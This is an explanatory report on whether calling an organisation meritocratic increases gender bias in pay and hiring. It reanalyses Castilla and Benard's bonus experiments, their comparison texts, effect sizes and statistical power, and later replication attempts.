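# Whether calling an organisation meritocratic increases bias in hiring and pay decisions

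## What the claim says and what would show it

A meritocracy is a system that gives out jobs, pay and power according to ability and effort, regardless of a person's family, sex or race. The British sociologist Michael Young popularised the word in 1958 with a satire about a new kind of elite. Most people now use it as praise, and employers have built the idea into their pay systems. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) cites a 2002 survey in which 90 per cent of large organisations had a merit pay plan.

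Emilio Castilla, who studies management at MIT, and Stephen Benard, a sociologist at Indiana University, proposed that announcing a meritocratic system can increase bias. Suppose two managers at different firms receive the same staff reviews, in which a man and a woman have each earned 4 out of 5 with equally warm comments. Each manager has a bonus pool to divide. The first reads in the company handbook that the firm evaluates all employees every year, while the second reads that raises and bonuses depend entirely on performance. Castilla and Benard predict that the second manager will favour the man more than the first does.

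The second handbook contains a merit statement, which is an organisation's claim that it hires, pays or promotes on performance alone. The paradox of meritocracy is the claimed effect that a merit statement increases evaluators' bias in favour of men or another advantaged group. Castilla and Benard reported this effect from three experiments on bonuses. Whether it extends to hiring, or to groups other than women, is a separate question. Castilla suggested in an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, that the effect occurs because managers may watch themselves less closely once someone has assured them that the organisation is fair.

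The subject has become more politically important since 21 January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025). In it he accuses major companies and public institutions of "diminishing the importance of individual merit" through diversity programmes. The order revokes a 1965 order on equal employment opportunity among federal contractors and bars the Labor Department from holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. Contractors and grant recipients must certify that they run no diversity programme that violates anti-discrimination law. A further order on contractors had followed by April 2026, according to the blog post *Changing the Narrative Parameters of Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Projects* (2026).

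The January 2025 order does not require companies to call themselves meritocracies, so any effect it has on merit statements depends on what firms choose to say once they drop the language of diversity. Friedman, a journalist writing for the Academy of Management, reports that the backlash against diversity programmes has led many organisations to make meritocracy their goal in hiring and promotion, though he gives no count.

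Castilla's own book, *The Meritocracy Paradox*, came out in the same year. In a conversation with Renee Bales published by Columbia University Press, he describes leaders who copy what successful companies do, such as putting a bold mission statement about equal opportunity on the website, before finding out what is wrong in their own firm. But he told MIT News that merit as a principle "beats a lot of the alternatives", and he recommends that firms publish their criteria and make someone responsible for checking the outcomes.

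### Statement, practice and belief

Discussions of the paradox often conflate a firm's statement that it rewards merit, a pay system that ties raises to performance ratings, and a manager's belief that merit decides who gets ahead. Any of these can exist without the others. A firm can say it rewards merit but pay by seniority, or base pay strictly on ratings without advertising it. A manager may believe that merit decides who gets ahead regardless of what the employer says.

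MIT Sloan's *What is a meritocracy paradox?*, a short definition from Castilla's business school, shows how easily the effects of a pay practice can be confused with those of believing a company is meritocratic. The definition covers any "organizational efforts to reward effort and ensure equal opportunity" that deepen unfairness. Its evidence is a study of bonuses in one company, but its list of possible causes includes managers' belief that their company is already meritocratic. It omits the experiments in which researchers varied whether an organisation was described as meritocratic. The distinction may not matter in a glossary entry, but it matters a good deal for the evidence, because a pay system can produce unequal bonuses for reasons unrelated to anyone feeling fair. For example, managers may have more freedom over bonuses than over base pay.

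Belief in meritocracy is also broader than a statement in a company handbook. In *Primes and Consequences*, Madeira, Costa-Lopes and colleagues (2019) reviewed experiments that tried to bring meritocratic beliefs to mind. They treat these beliefs as shared perceptions that may not match how a system works, and divide them into four parts: effort brings rewards, people control their own success, people can move up in society, and opportunities are equal. A manager could accept that bonuses at their firm depend on performance and still doubt that society gives everyone the same chance. An experiment in which people unscramble sentences about hard work may therefore help explain how a company's merit statement affects evaluators, but it does not test such a statement.

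The meaning of "merit" also varies. In a piece published by the business school IESE, Castilla defines it as ability, talent and effort, and deliberately excludes performance. He notes that companies that say they reward merit often mean results. The merit statements in his experiments with Benard refer to performance, so the experiments provide evidence about merit in the companies' sense.

### Merit does decide, or merit should decide

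A person can believe that rewards ought to follow merit without believing that they do. Psychologists call the first belief prescriptive and the second descriptive. *The Merit of Meritocracy* (Son Hing, Bobocel and colleagues, 2011) measured both with matched questionnaires that differed only in the verb. For example, the descriptive item "Success is possible for anyone who works hard enough" became prescriptive when "is" was replaced with "ought to be". Among 158 students, average agreement on a seven-point scale was 5.64 for the prescriptive items and 4.66 for the descriptive ones, and the two beliefs correlated at only .27.

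Students who thought that merit does decide scored somewhat higher on racism and on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Both correlations were weak (.17), and we can't tell from them which attitude came first. Students who thought merit should decide showed no such pattern. In a separate sample, the belief that merit does decide had a correlation of .16 with sexism, the attitude closest to the present question, which was too small in that sample to distinguish from chance.

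In a second study, Son Hing and colleagues asked 104 students to judge the hiring of a radio announcer. The successful candidate was a man who was weaker than his rival on three of four criteria. Half the students read that the rival was a woman, and half that the rival was another man. When the rival was a woman, students who doubted that society rewards merit judged the decision less fair the more strongly they wanted society to reward it. Among students who believed that society does reward merit, wanting it to made no reliable difference. The sample was small, and the students judged someone else's decision rather than making their own. The result still gives a reason to distinguish the two beliefs, because a commitment to merit may make people more likely to notice unfairness only if they think unfairness is possible.

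Merit statements mix instruction with description. The sentences that Castilla and Benard showed their participants included "All employees are to be rewarded fairly", which reads as an instruction, and "raises and bonuses are based entirely on the performance of the employee", which reads as a description. If bias increases because managers assume that decisions are already fair, the description should increase it. An instruction might reduce bias, since a manager who takes it seriously has a reason to check the numbers again. Castilla and Benard note that most Americans believe merit both should and does decide outcomes, so an American reader may not notice the difference between the two kinds of statement.

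### What a test needs

The man and the woman must have equal performance ratings, or a gap in their bonuses may reflect a gap in performance. Each set of written comments should describe the man for half the evaluators and the woman for the other half. Otherwise, the effect of a slightly warmer phrase could be mistaken for a preference for one sex.

Researchers must randomly assign evaluators to see either the merit statement or a comparison text. Firms that advertise a commitment to merit differ from other firms in industry, size, pay and the kind of manager they attract, and any of these could produce a larger gap. The comparison text should be similar in length and tone but not mention merit. Neutral wording is hard to write. If the comparison text stresses managers' discretion, for example, the experiment compares merit with discretion, and either could cause a difference between the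 groups.

The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

interaction = (man's bonus − woman's bonus, with the merit statement) − (man's bonus − woman's bonus, with the neutral text)

The invented figures below show why both brackets matter. Each row gives the average bonuses for a man and a woman who perform equally well in one possible experiment.

| What the statement did | Neutral text: man / woman | Merit statement: man / woman | Interaction |
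|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $420 / $380 | $420 / $380 | $0 |
| Created a bias | $400 / $400 | $420 / $380 | +$40 |
| Reduced a bias | $435 / $365 | $420 / $380 | −$30 |
| Removed a preference for women | $380 / $420 | $400 / $400 | +$40 |

Managers with the merit statement show the same $40 gap in each of the top three rows, although the statement had no effect in one, did harm in another and helped in the third. The interaction in the bottom row is as large as in the row where the statement created a bias, yet the managers do not end up favouring men. A positive interaction shows that the statement moved decisions in men's favour. Whether that is new discrimination against women depends on where the decisions stood before, so a reader needs both gaps as well as the difference between them.

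Retellings tend to leave out the comparison between the two groups of managers. Friedman mentions both groups but quotes Castilla only on the finding that managers in the "meritocratic condition" gave women lower bonuses than men of equal performance. That finding alone fits any of the top three rows. In his interview with MIT News, Castilla includes the comparison, with the words "compared to when meritocracy wasn't emphasized".

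A related mistake is to conclude that bias appears only under the merit statement because the gap is statistically significant there and not under the neutral text. Suppose the gap is $40 with the merit statement and $15 with the neutral text, and each figure has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of $18. Only the $40 gap passes the usual test of significance. But the difference between the gaps is $25, and its standard error is also about $25 because it combines the chance variation in both figures, so a difference of that size could easily be luck. Castilla and Benard note of their own data that tests within each condition cannot settle a claim about the difference between conditions, so they also tested that difference, known as the interaction. To estimate the interaction as precisely as a single gap, researchers need twice as many evaluators in each group.

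### Bias despite a policy and bias because of it

Many studies have found unequal pay in firms that reward performance. In most, researchers observed the firm only after it had adopted the policy, and Castilla and Benard acknowledge that such records cannot show whether inequality persists "in spite of" the policy or "because of" it. Castilla's earlier study of a large service company has this limitation.

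Few sociologists of organisations would be surprised to find inequality despite a policy meant to prevent it. One long-standing theory holds that firms adopt many formal procedures largely to look legitimate, and that such procedures therefore often fail to achieve their stated aims. Castilla and Benard point out that this theory generally predicts only failure, not the opposite of the intended result. Their hypothesis does predict the opposite, so it needs stronger evidence.

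The two readings also call for different remedies. If bias merely survives a merit statement, deleting the statement won't reduce it, and the firm should try something else, such as reviewing each manager's decisions. If the statement adds to the bias, publishing one without making other changes makes matters worse, and removing or rewording it may help.

### Why an assurance of fairness could release bias

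In 2003, Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman proposed the justification-suppression model, a general account of prejudice under which a sentence about fairness could make someone less fair. They assume that many people have prejudices they do not act on, because social norms or their own values hold them back. These people remain prejudiced, and they act on it when they find an acceptable reason, one that does not look like prejudice to others or to themselves. A manager who would never knowingly pay a woman less for being a woman might still give her a smaller bonus if the decision could pass as a judgement of performance.

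Castilla and Benard suggest two ways in which a merit statement might supply that reason. Working for a fair organisation and agreeing with its values could serve as moral credentials, or evidence that a manager is unprejudiced. The statement could also raise managers' self-perceived objectivity, the belief that their own judgments are unbiased, and so increase their trust in whatever they already assume about women and work.

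The model does not guarantee that a merit statement will increase bias. Norms against discrimination help restrain prejudice, and a merit statement can both reinforce such a norm and offer a way around it. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger. The account also requires evaluators to be biased before they hear any claim of fairness. Castilla and Benard accept this condition and would expect no paradox among evaluators with no conscious or unconscious gender bias.

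## The bonus experiments that introduced the paradox of meritocracy

Castilla and Benard tested their prediction in three experiments with 445 people at a business school in the northeastern United States, most of them MBA students aged about 30. Study 1 had 229 participants, study 2 had 115 and study 3 had 101. Participants in study 1 averaged almost six years of work experience and 2.4 years as managers. About a fifth of them had never managed employees, though Quartz describes all 445 participants as having done so.

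Each participant played a manager who set bonuses at ServiceOne, an invented service company modelled on a real firm. The manager based the bonuses on scores that a supervisor had already given each employee's work. Castilla had argued in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (2008), an analysis of one firm's pay records, that splitting the work gives bias two chances to enter. A supervisor may score some people too low, and even if the scores are fair, the manager may discount some of them when setting pay. Castilla and Benard fixed the scores in advance, so any gap in bonuses had to arise when participants set them.

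Two of the three staff reviews described equally good consultants, Michael Taylor and Patricia Anderson, who had the same job title, unit and supervisor. Each had a score of 4 out of 5, three sentences of praise and two of criticism. One set of comments described a hard worker who solved clients' problems quickly but whose projects had gone over budget. The other described someone who wrote detailed proposals but took on too many projects at once. Half the participants read the first set under Michael's name and half under Patricia's. The third employee, Robert Miller, scored 3 and sometimes missed minor deadlines. Castilla and Benard included him to make participants less likely to guess that the exercise was about gender.

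Participants had $1,000 to divide among the three employees. In study 1, they gave Robert about $155 on average and left about $55 unspent, so a larger bonus for Michael usually meant a smaller one for Patricia. Participants knew from the start that the employees were fictional.

### Three versions of the core values

Before the reviews, participants read a page listing ServiceOne's five core values. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions, and the rest of the packet was the same for everyone. One version was always the merit statement. The other stressed managers' discretion in studies 1 and 2 and described evaluation procedures in study 3. The table paraphrases all three texts.

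| Merit statement (all studies) | Discretion text (studies 1 and 2) | Procedure text (study 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceOne should reward all employees fairly | ServiceOne should evaluate all employees regularly | ServiceOne should evaluate all employees regularly |
| Performance determines who deserves a raise | The manager determines who deserves a raise | Evaluation forms contain scores and written comments |
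| Raises and bonuses depend entirely on performance | Raises and bonuses depend on the manager's discretion | Evaluations go into the official personnel file |
| Employees win promotion when their performance earns it | Employees win promotion when the manager decides they deserve it | Each employee has a yearly discussion of the evaluation |
| The goal is to reward everyone equitably every year | The goal is to evaluate everyone every year | The goal is to evaluate everyone every year |

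Participants ticked each value they agreed with. Castilla and Benard wanted them to feel that they shared the company's goals, as a real manager might. They note that this resembles a step in earlier experiments on moral credentials, in which people first had the chance to reject sexist statements. Because participants read the merit statement and were also invited to endorse it, a manager who only skims the same words in a handbook may react less.

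The merit statement also combines fairness, in its opening and closing lines, with pay for performance, in the three lines between them. No group read one without the other, so we can't tell whether a firm that promises performance pay without mentioning fairness should expect the same result.

### The bonuses

The next table gives the average bonuses. A positive gap means Michael received more than Patricia. The interaction is the gap under the merit statement minus the gap under the comparison text.

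| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 229 | 115 | 101 |
| Comparison text | Discretion | Discretion | Procedure |
| Michael / Patricia, comparison text | $368.16 / $419.69 | $363.60 / $410.50 | $399.66 / $401.66 |
| Gap, comparison text | −$52 | −$47 | −$2 |
| Michael / Patricia, merit statement | $418.75 / $372.37 | $412.30 / $378.37 | $420.10 / $374.02 |
| Gap, merit statement | +$46 | +$34 | +$46 |
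| Interaction | $98 | $81 | $48 |
| F for the interaction | 18.79 (p < .001) | 10.13 (p = .001) | 2.00 (p = .161) |

In every study, participants who read the merit statement gave Michael a bonus 9 to 12 per cent larger than Patricia's. Participants who read the discretion text instead gave Patricia about $50 more than Michael. Castilla and Benard had not predicted this preference for women. In both studies that used the discretion text, it contributed more to the interaction between text and gender than the preference for Michael did.

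Study 2 repeated study 1 with one change. The weak employee in study 1, Robert, was a man, and people often compare men with men and women with women when they judge pay. Michael might have looked good beside Robert, while Patricia had no weaker woman to be compared with. Castilla and Benard therefore replaced Robert with an equally weak employee called Linda. If the comparison with Robert had produced Michael's larger bonus, Patricia should now have received the larger one. Michael's bonus was still larger, though by a somewhat smaller margin.

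The interaction in study 1 was significant among both the 163 men and the 64 women, and the researchers found no sign that its size depended on the participant's sex (p = .98). This fits an explanation based on stereotypes shared by men and women better than one based on men favouring other men.

Castilla and Benard also considered whether participants had taken words such as "fairly" and "equitably" as a hint that ServiceOne favoured women. Participants might then have suspected that Patricia owed her score to lenient standards and marked her down. To check, the researchers asked how far each employee's success came from ability, effort, luck, an easy job or help from others. Participants credited Patricia's success to effort more often than Michael's, regardless of which text they had read. The answers do not support the idea of a backlash, although some participants may have been unwilling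 to admit to one.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Castilla and Benard used the same data to calculate how much a higher score was worth. In study 1, Michael's 4 earned him $218 more than Robert's 3 under the discretion text and $260 more under the merit statement. In study 2, Patricia's 4 earned her $282 more than Linda's 3 under the discretion text and $228 more under the merit statement. The higher score was therefore worth about $40 more to a man and over $50 less to a woman under the merit statement, although the fall for women was not significant on its own. The difference between these changes was significant (p = .029), but it compares men in one study with women in another, and the researchers had not randomly assigned participants between the studies.

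All participants judged the same man and the same woman. This does little to distort the interaction within each study, because both groups saw the same two names. But the experiments don't show how far the result applies to other men and women, other jobs or other scores. Castilla and Benard call for tests with different jobs, performance levels and groups, including ethnic minorities and immigrants.

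### Why the discretion text may have helped Patricia

Castilla and Benard suspected that the discretion text had made participants wary. A company that leaves raises to the manager's discretion sounds like one where prejudice could affect pay. Participants may have given Patricia extra money because they thought her supervisor had scored her too low. This is called correction, which means adjusting a decision to offset bias that people suspect in themselves or in the information they receive.

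People who try to correct for a bias can overcorrect. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) say that to correct for a bias, people must look for one, find a possible source, have some theory of its direction and strength, and be willing and able to adjust. The size of the adjustment depends on that theory, so people who overestimate a bias end up with the opposite one, and people who wrongly suspect a bias create one.

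Petty and his co-authors showed this with a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. They gave it to 120 students at Ohio State University, who first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or insulted their university. Students who received no special instruction agreed more with the speaker who had praised it. Their support for the exams, on a standardised scale, averaged 0.18 after the friendly interview and −0.35 after the hostile one. Other students were told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, and the pattern slightly reversed, with averages of −0.07 for the friendly speaker and 0.23 for the hostile one. In a second experiment, some students thought hard about the speech and, without any instruction, paid no attention to how likeable the speaker was. When the researchers told such students to correct for it anyway, the disliked speaker was more persuasive.

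The effect of warning people about a bias is hard to predict. A 1994 review quoted by Econlib reports that awareness of a bias removed it in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little or too much.

People can also prefer a highly rated woman because of what they infer from her rating. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted questions on a large online mathematics forum under male and female usernames. Other users' votes on each question add to the poster's public reputation score. Questions from new accounts earned less reputation when the username was female. The researchers then built up other accounts until their reputations were in the top quarter of the forum, randomly assigned them male and female names, and posted more questions. Questions from these accounts earned more reputation when the username was female.

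Bohren and her co-authors explain the reversal with a model in which some voters underrate women and others, knowing this, infer that a woman had to do better work than a man to earn the same reputation. Participants who read the discretion text could likewise have inferred that Patricia's 4 reflected better work than Michael's. The extra $50 would then reflect an estimate of her true performance, and explaining it would not require participants to have felt guilty or feared looking prejudiced.

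Either version of the correction account changes what the results of studies 1 and 2 mean. People who read the merit statement may have felt no need to correct, because it said that ServiceOne rewards everyone fairly. The interaction would then be positive even if the statement had created no bias, since much of it would come from the merit group not making a correction that the other group made. A firm that looked only at the $98 figure would overestimate the harm from its own merit statement, unless its alternative was to tell managers that bonuses were up to them.

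But correction alone cannot explain why Michael received a larger bonus under the merit statement. If those participants had simply trusted the equal scores, they would have paid the two employees equally. A critic who relies on correction must also assume that people favour Michael by about $46 when nothing puts them on guard. On this account, the merit statement leaves that bias unchanged, and the discretion text makes people overcorrect for it.

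One of Castilla and Benard's measurements fits poorly with their version of the account. After setting the bonuses in study 1, participants rated the supervisor's accuracy, competence and fairness, and the ratings did not differ between the two groups. If readers of the discretion text had distrusted Patricia's score, they should have rated her supervisor as less fair. The discretion text is about the manager who decides on raises and bonuses, and participants played that role, so it may instead have reminded them that the decision was theirs and that they could be accused of bias. Castilla and Benard mention a similar possibility in a footnote, that participants favoured Patricia to avoid looking prejudiced.

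### What happened when the discretion wording went

Study 3 was meant to settle whether differences in managers' discretion explained the merit statement's effect. Castilla and Benard wrote the procedure text and asked 21 undergraduates to rate how much discretion managers would have under each set of values, from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal). The average ratings were 6.24 for the discretion text, 3.67 for the merit statement and 3.95 for the procedure text. The difference between the merit statement and the procedure text was well within chance, so a difference in discretion could not easily explain any remaining effect of the merit statement.

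With the procedure text, Patricia's advantage in the comparison group fell to $2. Michael still led by $46 under the merit statement, which is significant on its own (p = .018 one-sided, or about .036 two-sided). But the claim is about the interaction, the $48 difference between these two results, which was not significant. Castilla and Benard write that it "only approached significance" and call this unsurprising, since the gap in the comparison group had disappeared. That explains why the interaction shrank, but it does not make up for the missing evidence, because a comparison without the discretion wording is the fairer test of a merit statement.

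In their abstract, Castilla and Benard say their main finding, Michael's lead under the merit statement, is consistent across the three studies, and it is. But they hypothesised that his lead would be larger with the statement than without it, and the results for that comparison are less consistent.

To compare the studies on one scale, we can convert each F value into Cohen's d. Here d is the interaction divided by the standard deviation of the man–woman gap, which measures how much the gap varied from one participant to another. When the two groups are about equal in size,

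d ≈ 2√(F/N)

where N is the number of participants. This gives 0.57 for study 1, 0.59 for study 2 and 0.28 for study 3. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect in study 3 was therefore about half the size of the others, once the comparison text no longer pushed participants towards Patricia.

Study 3 was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of people needed in each group is about

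n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d = 0.28, this comes to about 200 participants in each group, or 400 in all. Study 3 had 101 in all, which gave it roughly a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the effect had been as large as in study 1, the chance would have been about 80 per cent.

The margins of error show the same problem in dollars. F is the square of the ratio of the interaction to its standard error, so dividing the interaction by √F gives the standard error. The resulting 95 per cent confidence interval is about $53 to $142 in study 1, $31 to $131 in study 2 and −$19 to $116 in study 3. The study 3 result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than the $98 in study 1.

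We should be just as careful about the claim that rewording the comparison text removed the preference for Patricia. The gap in her favour was $52 with the discretion text in study 1 and $2 with the procedure text in study 3. The difference of about $50 has a standard error of about $32, so chance alone could produce it. Castilla and Benard acknowledge that study 3 supports the correction account only indirectly, because no experiment randomly assigned people to one text or the other.

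The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the roughly 50 people who read the procedure text. If the true gap between Michael's and Patricia's bonuses in this group was near zero, people who read nothing about merit treat the two alike, and the merit statement creates a bias. If the gap was near $46 in Michael's favour, the statement had no effect. The confidence interval runs from about $55 in Patricia's favour to $51 in Michael's, so it includes both possibilities. The observed gap of $2 makes the first more likely, but a larger sample could have distinguished them.

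The procedure text is not entirely neutral either. It says that evaluations go into an official file and that every employee gets to discuss theirs each year. Participants may have taken this to mean that someone could look at their decisions later. If so, the text could have reduced a preference for Michael that they would have shown after reading nothing, and part of the $48 would be due to the benefit of record-keeping. A design with four groups, who read about merit, discretion, procedures or nothing, would separate these effects.

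Popular accounts of the experiments rarely mention the change of wording. MIT Sloan's *When Fair Goes Foul*, the press release that announced the results, describes a comparison group that read nothing about fairness or performance pay, but does not mention that most of these participants read about managers' discretion instead. It also reports that men received "more than $50" extra under the merit statement, but their leads were $46, $34 and $46. Friedman's *Why Putting the Merit in Meritocracy Isn't Easy* describes the comparison organisation as one with a standard annual performance review. That fits study 3, the only study in which the interaction was not significant.

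### How far participants believed the merit statement

After participants had submitted their bonuses and ratings, they answered a few questions about ServiceOne as a manipulation check, which tests whether a text changed the belief it was supposed to change. In study 1, people who had read the merit statement gave the company an average of 4.05 on a 7-point scale for being meritocratic, against 3.57 among those who had read the discretion text. The average fairness ratings, also on a 7-point scale, were 3.67 and 3.25 respectively. Both differences are significant, and Castilla and Benard conclude that the manipulation worked.

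The merit statement moved readers a little. On a scale from 1 to 7, it brought the average rating to the midpoint of 4 for merit and left it below the midpoint for fairness. It did not convince readers that their company was fair, change their view of the evaluation process, or make them more willing to have their own work judged by that process. A business student may well discount a list of corporate values, and a manager with ten years at the company may discount it even more.

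The low ratings don't fit well with the usual explanation of the paradox. Castilla says in his interview with Columbia University Press that the label can make people feel fairer and more objective than they are, and that this feeling "licenses biased behavior". If this feeling fully explained the result of study 1, the statement should have changed people's sense of fairness at least as much as it changed their bonuses. It raised the ratings of merit and fairness by about 0.34 standard deviations, but the gap in bonuses by 0.57.

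This comparison is only suggestive. One question answered afterwards is a crude measure of belief, and people who had just paid Michael more may have adjusted their opinion of the company to match. The pattern was also different in studies 2 and 3. The statement raised the two ratings by about half a standard deviation in both studies, but its effect on bonuses was 0.59 in study 2 and only 0.28 in study 3. The statement may still have affected bonuses in some way that did not depend on people believing ServiceOne to be fair.

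The statement may instead have changed how participants understood their task. Someone told that bonuses depend entirely on performance may look harder for differences between two nearly identical reviews, and stereotypes could then influence which employee they favour. Someone told to use discretion might feel freer to award bonuses for other reasons, such as encouragement. Neither explanation requires managers to feel virtuous or objective. The greater reward for Michael's higher score under the merit statement fits the first explanation, but it also fits the authors' explanations.

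Castilla and Benard did not measure what caused the effect they found. They say that doing so was beyond the scope of their study, and suggest moral credentials and self-perceived objectivity as possible explanations for others to test. They did not ask participants how objective or unprejudiced they felt, or record how long they spent checking their decisions. Their question about fairness was about the company, but both explanations depend on what people believe about themselves. Castilla later spoke more confidently, telling Friedman that the emphasis on meritocracy "made managers less likely to question their own decisions". That may be true, but the three experiments provide no evidence on how often anyone questioned a decision.

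### Hiring, promotion and dismissal

Participants also rated Michael and Patricia on four other questions. Three were about whether the company should promote each employee, whether it should dismiss them, and how successful they would be in future. The fourth was "Do you think hiring this employee was the right decision?" Both employees already worked at ServiceOne and had good reviews, so participants were judging a hire that someone else had made, not choosing between applicants. Citing the experiments as evidence about hiring decisions therefore extends them beyond the bonus decisions they studied.

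The merit statement moved the ratings in Michael's favour on all four questions, but by less than it moved the bonuses. The table gives each interaction as a d value, calculated as before, with two-sided p-values.

| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.57 (p < .001) | 0.59 (p = .001) |
| Hiring was right | 0.20 (p = .13) | 0.16 (p = .39) |
| Promotion | 0.16 (p = .22) | 0.09 (p = .63) |
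| Dismissal | 0.25 (p = .06) | 0.24 (p = .20) |
| Future success | 0.25 (p = .06) | 0.39 (p = .04) |

Only the prediction of future success in study 2 reached the usual standard of significance. Castilla and Benard report smaller p-values for study 1 in their main comparison of outcomes because they used one-sided tests there. Their one-sided p of .062 for promotion also seems to be an error, since the F value of 1.52 in their table implies about .11. For study 3, they say the other outcomes followed the same pattern but do not report the numbers.

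Participants in study 1 also had to name the employee who most deserved a bonus, a promotion and so on. They named Michael more often under the merit statement than under the discretion text, but these differences were not significant either.

Castilla and Benard had predicted weaker effects outside bonuses, because bias is riskier when others can see it. Colleagues notice who gets a promotion and who loses a job, but they seldom know the size of each other's bonuses. A woman passed over for promotion can point to the man who got the post, and a manager who expects that challenge has a reason to be careful. Even when nobody else is looking, managers may find it easier to excuse to themselves paying a woman $40 less than promoting a man over her. Castilla had earlier found a similar pattern in records from a large service company, with gaps in pay rises but not in promotions or dismissals.

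The prediction is sensible, but the experiments do not test it well. They were done on paper with fictional employees, so no colleague could see the decisions and no employee could challenge them. Visibility could matter only if participants imagined how each decision would look in a real firm. A direct test would tell half the participants that the whole team would see the bonuses and the other half that the amounts would stay private.

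The bonus question also differed from the others in ways unrelated to visibility. Participants had a fixed sum to divide, so they had to weigh Michael against Patricia. On the rating questions they could give both the same high mark, and many probably did, since the averages for the hiring question were close to 6 out of 7. Ratings that high leave little room for small preferences to show. Choosing the single most deserving employee also forced a comparison, but it measured preferences less precisely than dollar amounts because it didn't record how strongly participants favoured their choice.

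Hiring is only partly a visible decision. For their argument about visibility, Castilla and Benard cite, among other studies, Petersen and Saporta's *The Opportunity Structure for Discrimination* (2004), which analysed everyone who entered professional and managerial jobs at a large American service organisation between 1978 and 1986. Petersen and Saporta call the hiring process the point where discrimination is "most feasible". Colleagues can see who got the job, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know who else applied or how good they were. If the harm from a merit statement depends on the opportunity to discriminate, it might be at least as great in hiring as in bonuses.

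### Where the authors expect the effect

Castilla and Benard name three conditions that should limit the paradox. The first is that evaluators already have a bias. They think this condition is easy to meet because many people hold unconscious stereotypes, but they did not measure their participants' attitudes. In study 3, participants who read the procedure text gave Michael and Patricia almost equal bonuses. By Castilla and Benard's account, these participants were holding back a bias, but the bonuses alone can't distinguish them from people who had none.

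The second condition is how the organisation words its values and presents them to staff. Participants read the merit statement as five short lines, with a place to tick and no suggestion that they might be biased themselves. Castilla and Benard expect a weaker effect where the rest of a firm's culture and practices keep managers from feeling sure that they are fair. For example, a company could state last year's pay gaps right after the sentence about rewarding performance.

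The third condition is the set of procedures around the decision. The authors expect less bias where managers must explain their decisions to someone who can question them (accountability), where others in the organisation can see pay criteria, decisions or outcomes (transparency), and where managers have limited discretion. They base this condition on other research because they left all of these procedures out of the experiments to study the statement by itself.

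The advice about discretion is easy to confuse with the results of studies 1 and 2, where the group that read about discretion was the one that did not favour Michael. Both groups had the same freedom to divide the $1,000 and differed only in what they read about it. The paper's third condition concerns how much freedom a manager really has. A firm that told its managers to use their discretion, hoping to get the comparison group's result, would be relying on them to suspect a bias and correct for it by the right amount.

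## Later experiments that changed what evaluators were told

Castilla and Benard's result comes from one team, one business school and one pair of invented employees. The most useful replication would keep their bonus task and merit statement, drop the discretion text, and recruit the roughly 400 participants that study 3 needed. The researchers would also preregister it by publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they could not pick whichever analysis gave the best result.

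Madeira and colleagues reviewed research on merit and disadvantaged groups and found no experiment, preregistered or not, in which another team repeated Castilla and Benard's work with the original texts. They searched four databases for articles and dissertations, and looked for unpublished work until January 2019. Only four of the 33 experiments they included measured the bonuses that people gave to male and female employees. Three were Castilla and Benard's own, and the fourth, a master's thesis by B. J. Thomson, used a different comparison text. A preregistered repeat may have appeared since the review.

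### The four bonus experiments

In all four experiments, the woman did worse relative to the man under the merit text than under the comparison text. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the results come from the same team and the difference in study 3 could be due to chance. Madeira and colleagues did not combine the results in their review into one estimate, because the experiments differed too much in design and many did not report enough data.

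The reviewers also report that merit texts had no effect on hiring or promotion decisions. Their evidence is Castilla and Benard's study 1, where the hiring question was about a past hire. Their hiring figure also looks doubtful. They report that the merit statement moved hiring ratings in the man's favour by 0.02 standard deviations, but the F value in the original paper implies about 0.20. Neither number differs reliably from zero in a sample of 229.

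In Thomson's experiment at California State University, Sacramento, 166 psychology undergraduates read a mission statement from a company that rewarded either merit or seniority. They then played a manager working through a tray of tasks, one of which was to appraise staff. Thomson also measured how long they spent on the appraisal. Thomson expected men to show a larger effect than women, but they did not. Castilla and Benard's study 1 also found no larger effect among men.

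The reviewers calculated that the woman's bonus was 0.47 standard deviations below the man's in the seniority group and 1.69 below it in the merit group. If the bonuses followed a bell curve, a gap of 1.69 would put about 95 per cent of the man's bonuses above the woman's average. The corresponding gap in Castilla and Benard's study 1 was 0.31.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale. The reviewers' confidence intervals for Thomson's two gaps fit groups of about 88 and 77 people, together almost the whole sample, so each participant seems to have set a bonus for both the man and the woman. For Thomson's study, the reviewers divided the gap by the spread of the bonuses. For Castilla and Benard's, they divided it by the spread of the gap, which is usually larger when people share out a fixed sum. If each participant's two bonuses were unrelated, Thomson's 1.69 would become about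 1.2 on Castilla and Benard's scale, and the interaction would be about 0.9, still well above the 0.57 in study 1.

The effect is large enough to question whether the two appraisals were equally good. Castilla and Benard swapped the comments between the man and the woman. If Thomson did not do the same, a slightly better appraisal for the man could produce the whole pattern without any gender bias. Participants who had to reward merit would pay him more for it, while those who had to reward seniority would mostly ignore it.

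Even if the appraisals matched perfectly, the seniority text would complicate the comparison because it gives managers a different rule for setting bonuses. Under that rule, two employees with equal service should receive equal amounts. A merit text leaves managers to judge who did better, which gives stereotypes more room to influence bonuses. Thomson's comparison therefore measures the effect of changing a firm's stated policy from seniority to merit. It does not isolate the effect of adding a merit statement at a firm that already pays for performance.

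Thomson checked that people understood the texts in a pilot with 54 participants. Of the 27 who read the merit text, 25 identified the pay system correctly. For the seniority text, the review reports 25 answers, of which 18 were correct. This shows that most readers could name the system, but not whether they believed it was fair. The explanation based on managers feeling fair depends on that belief.

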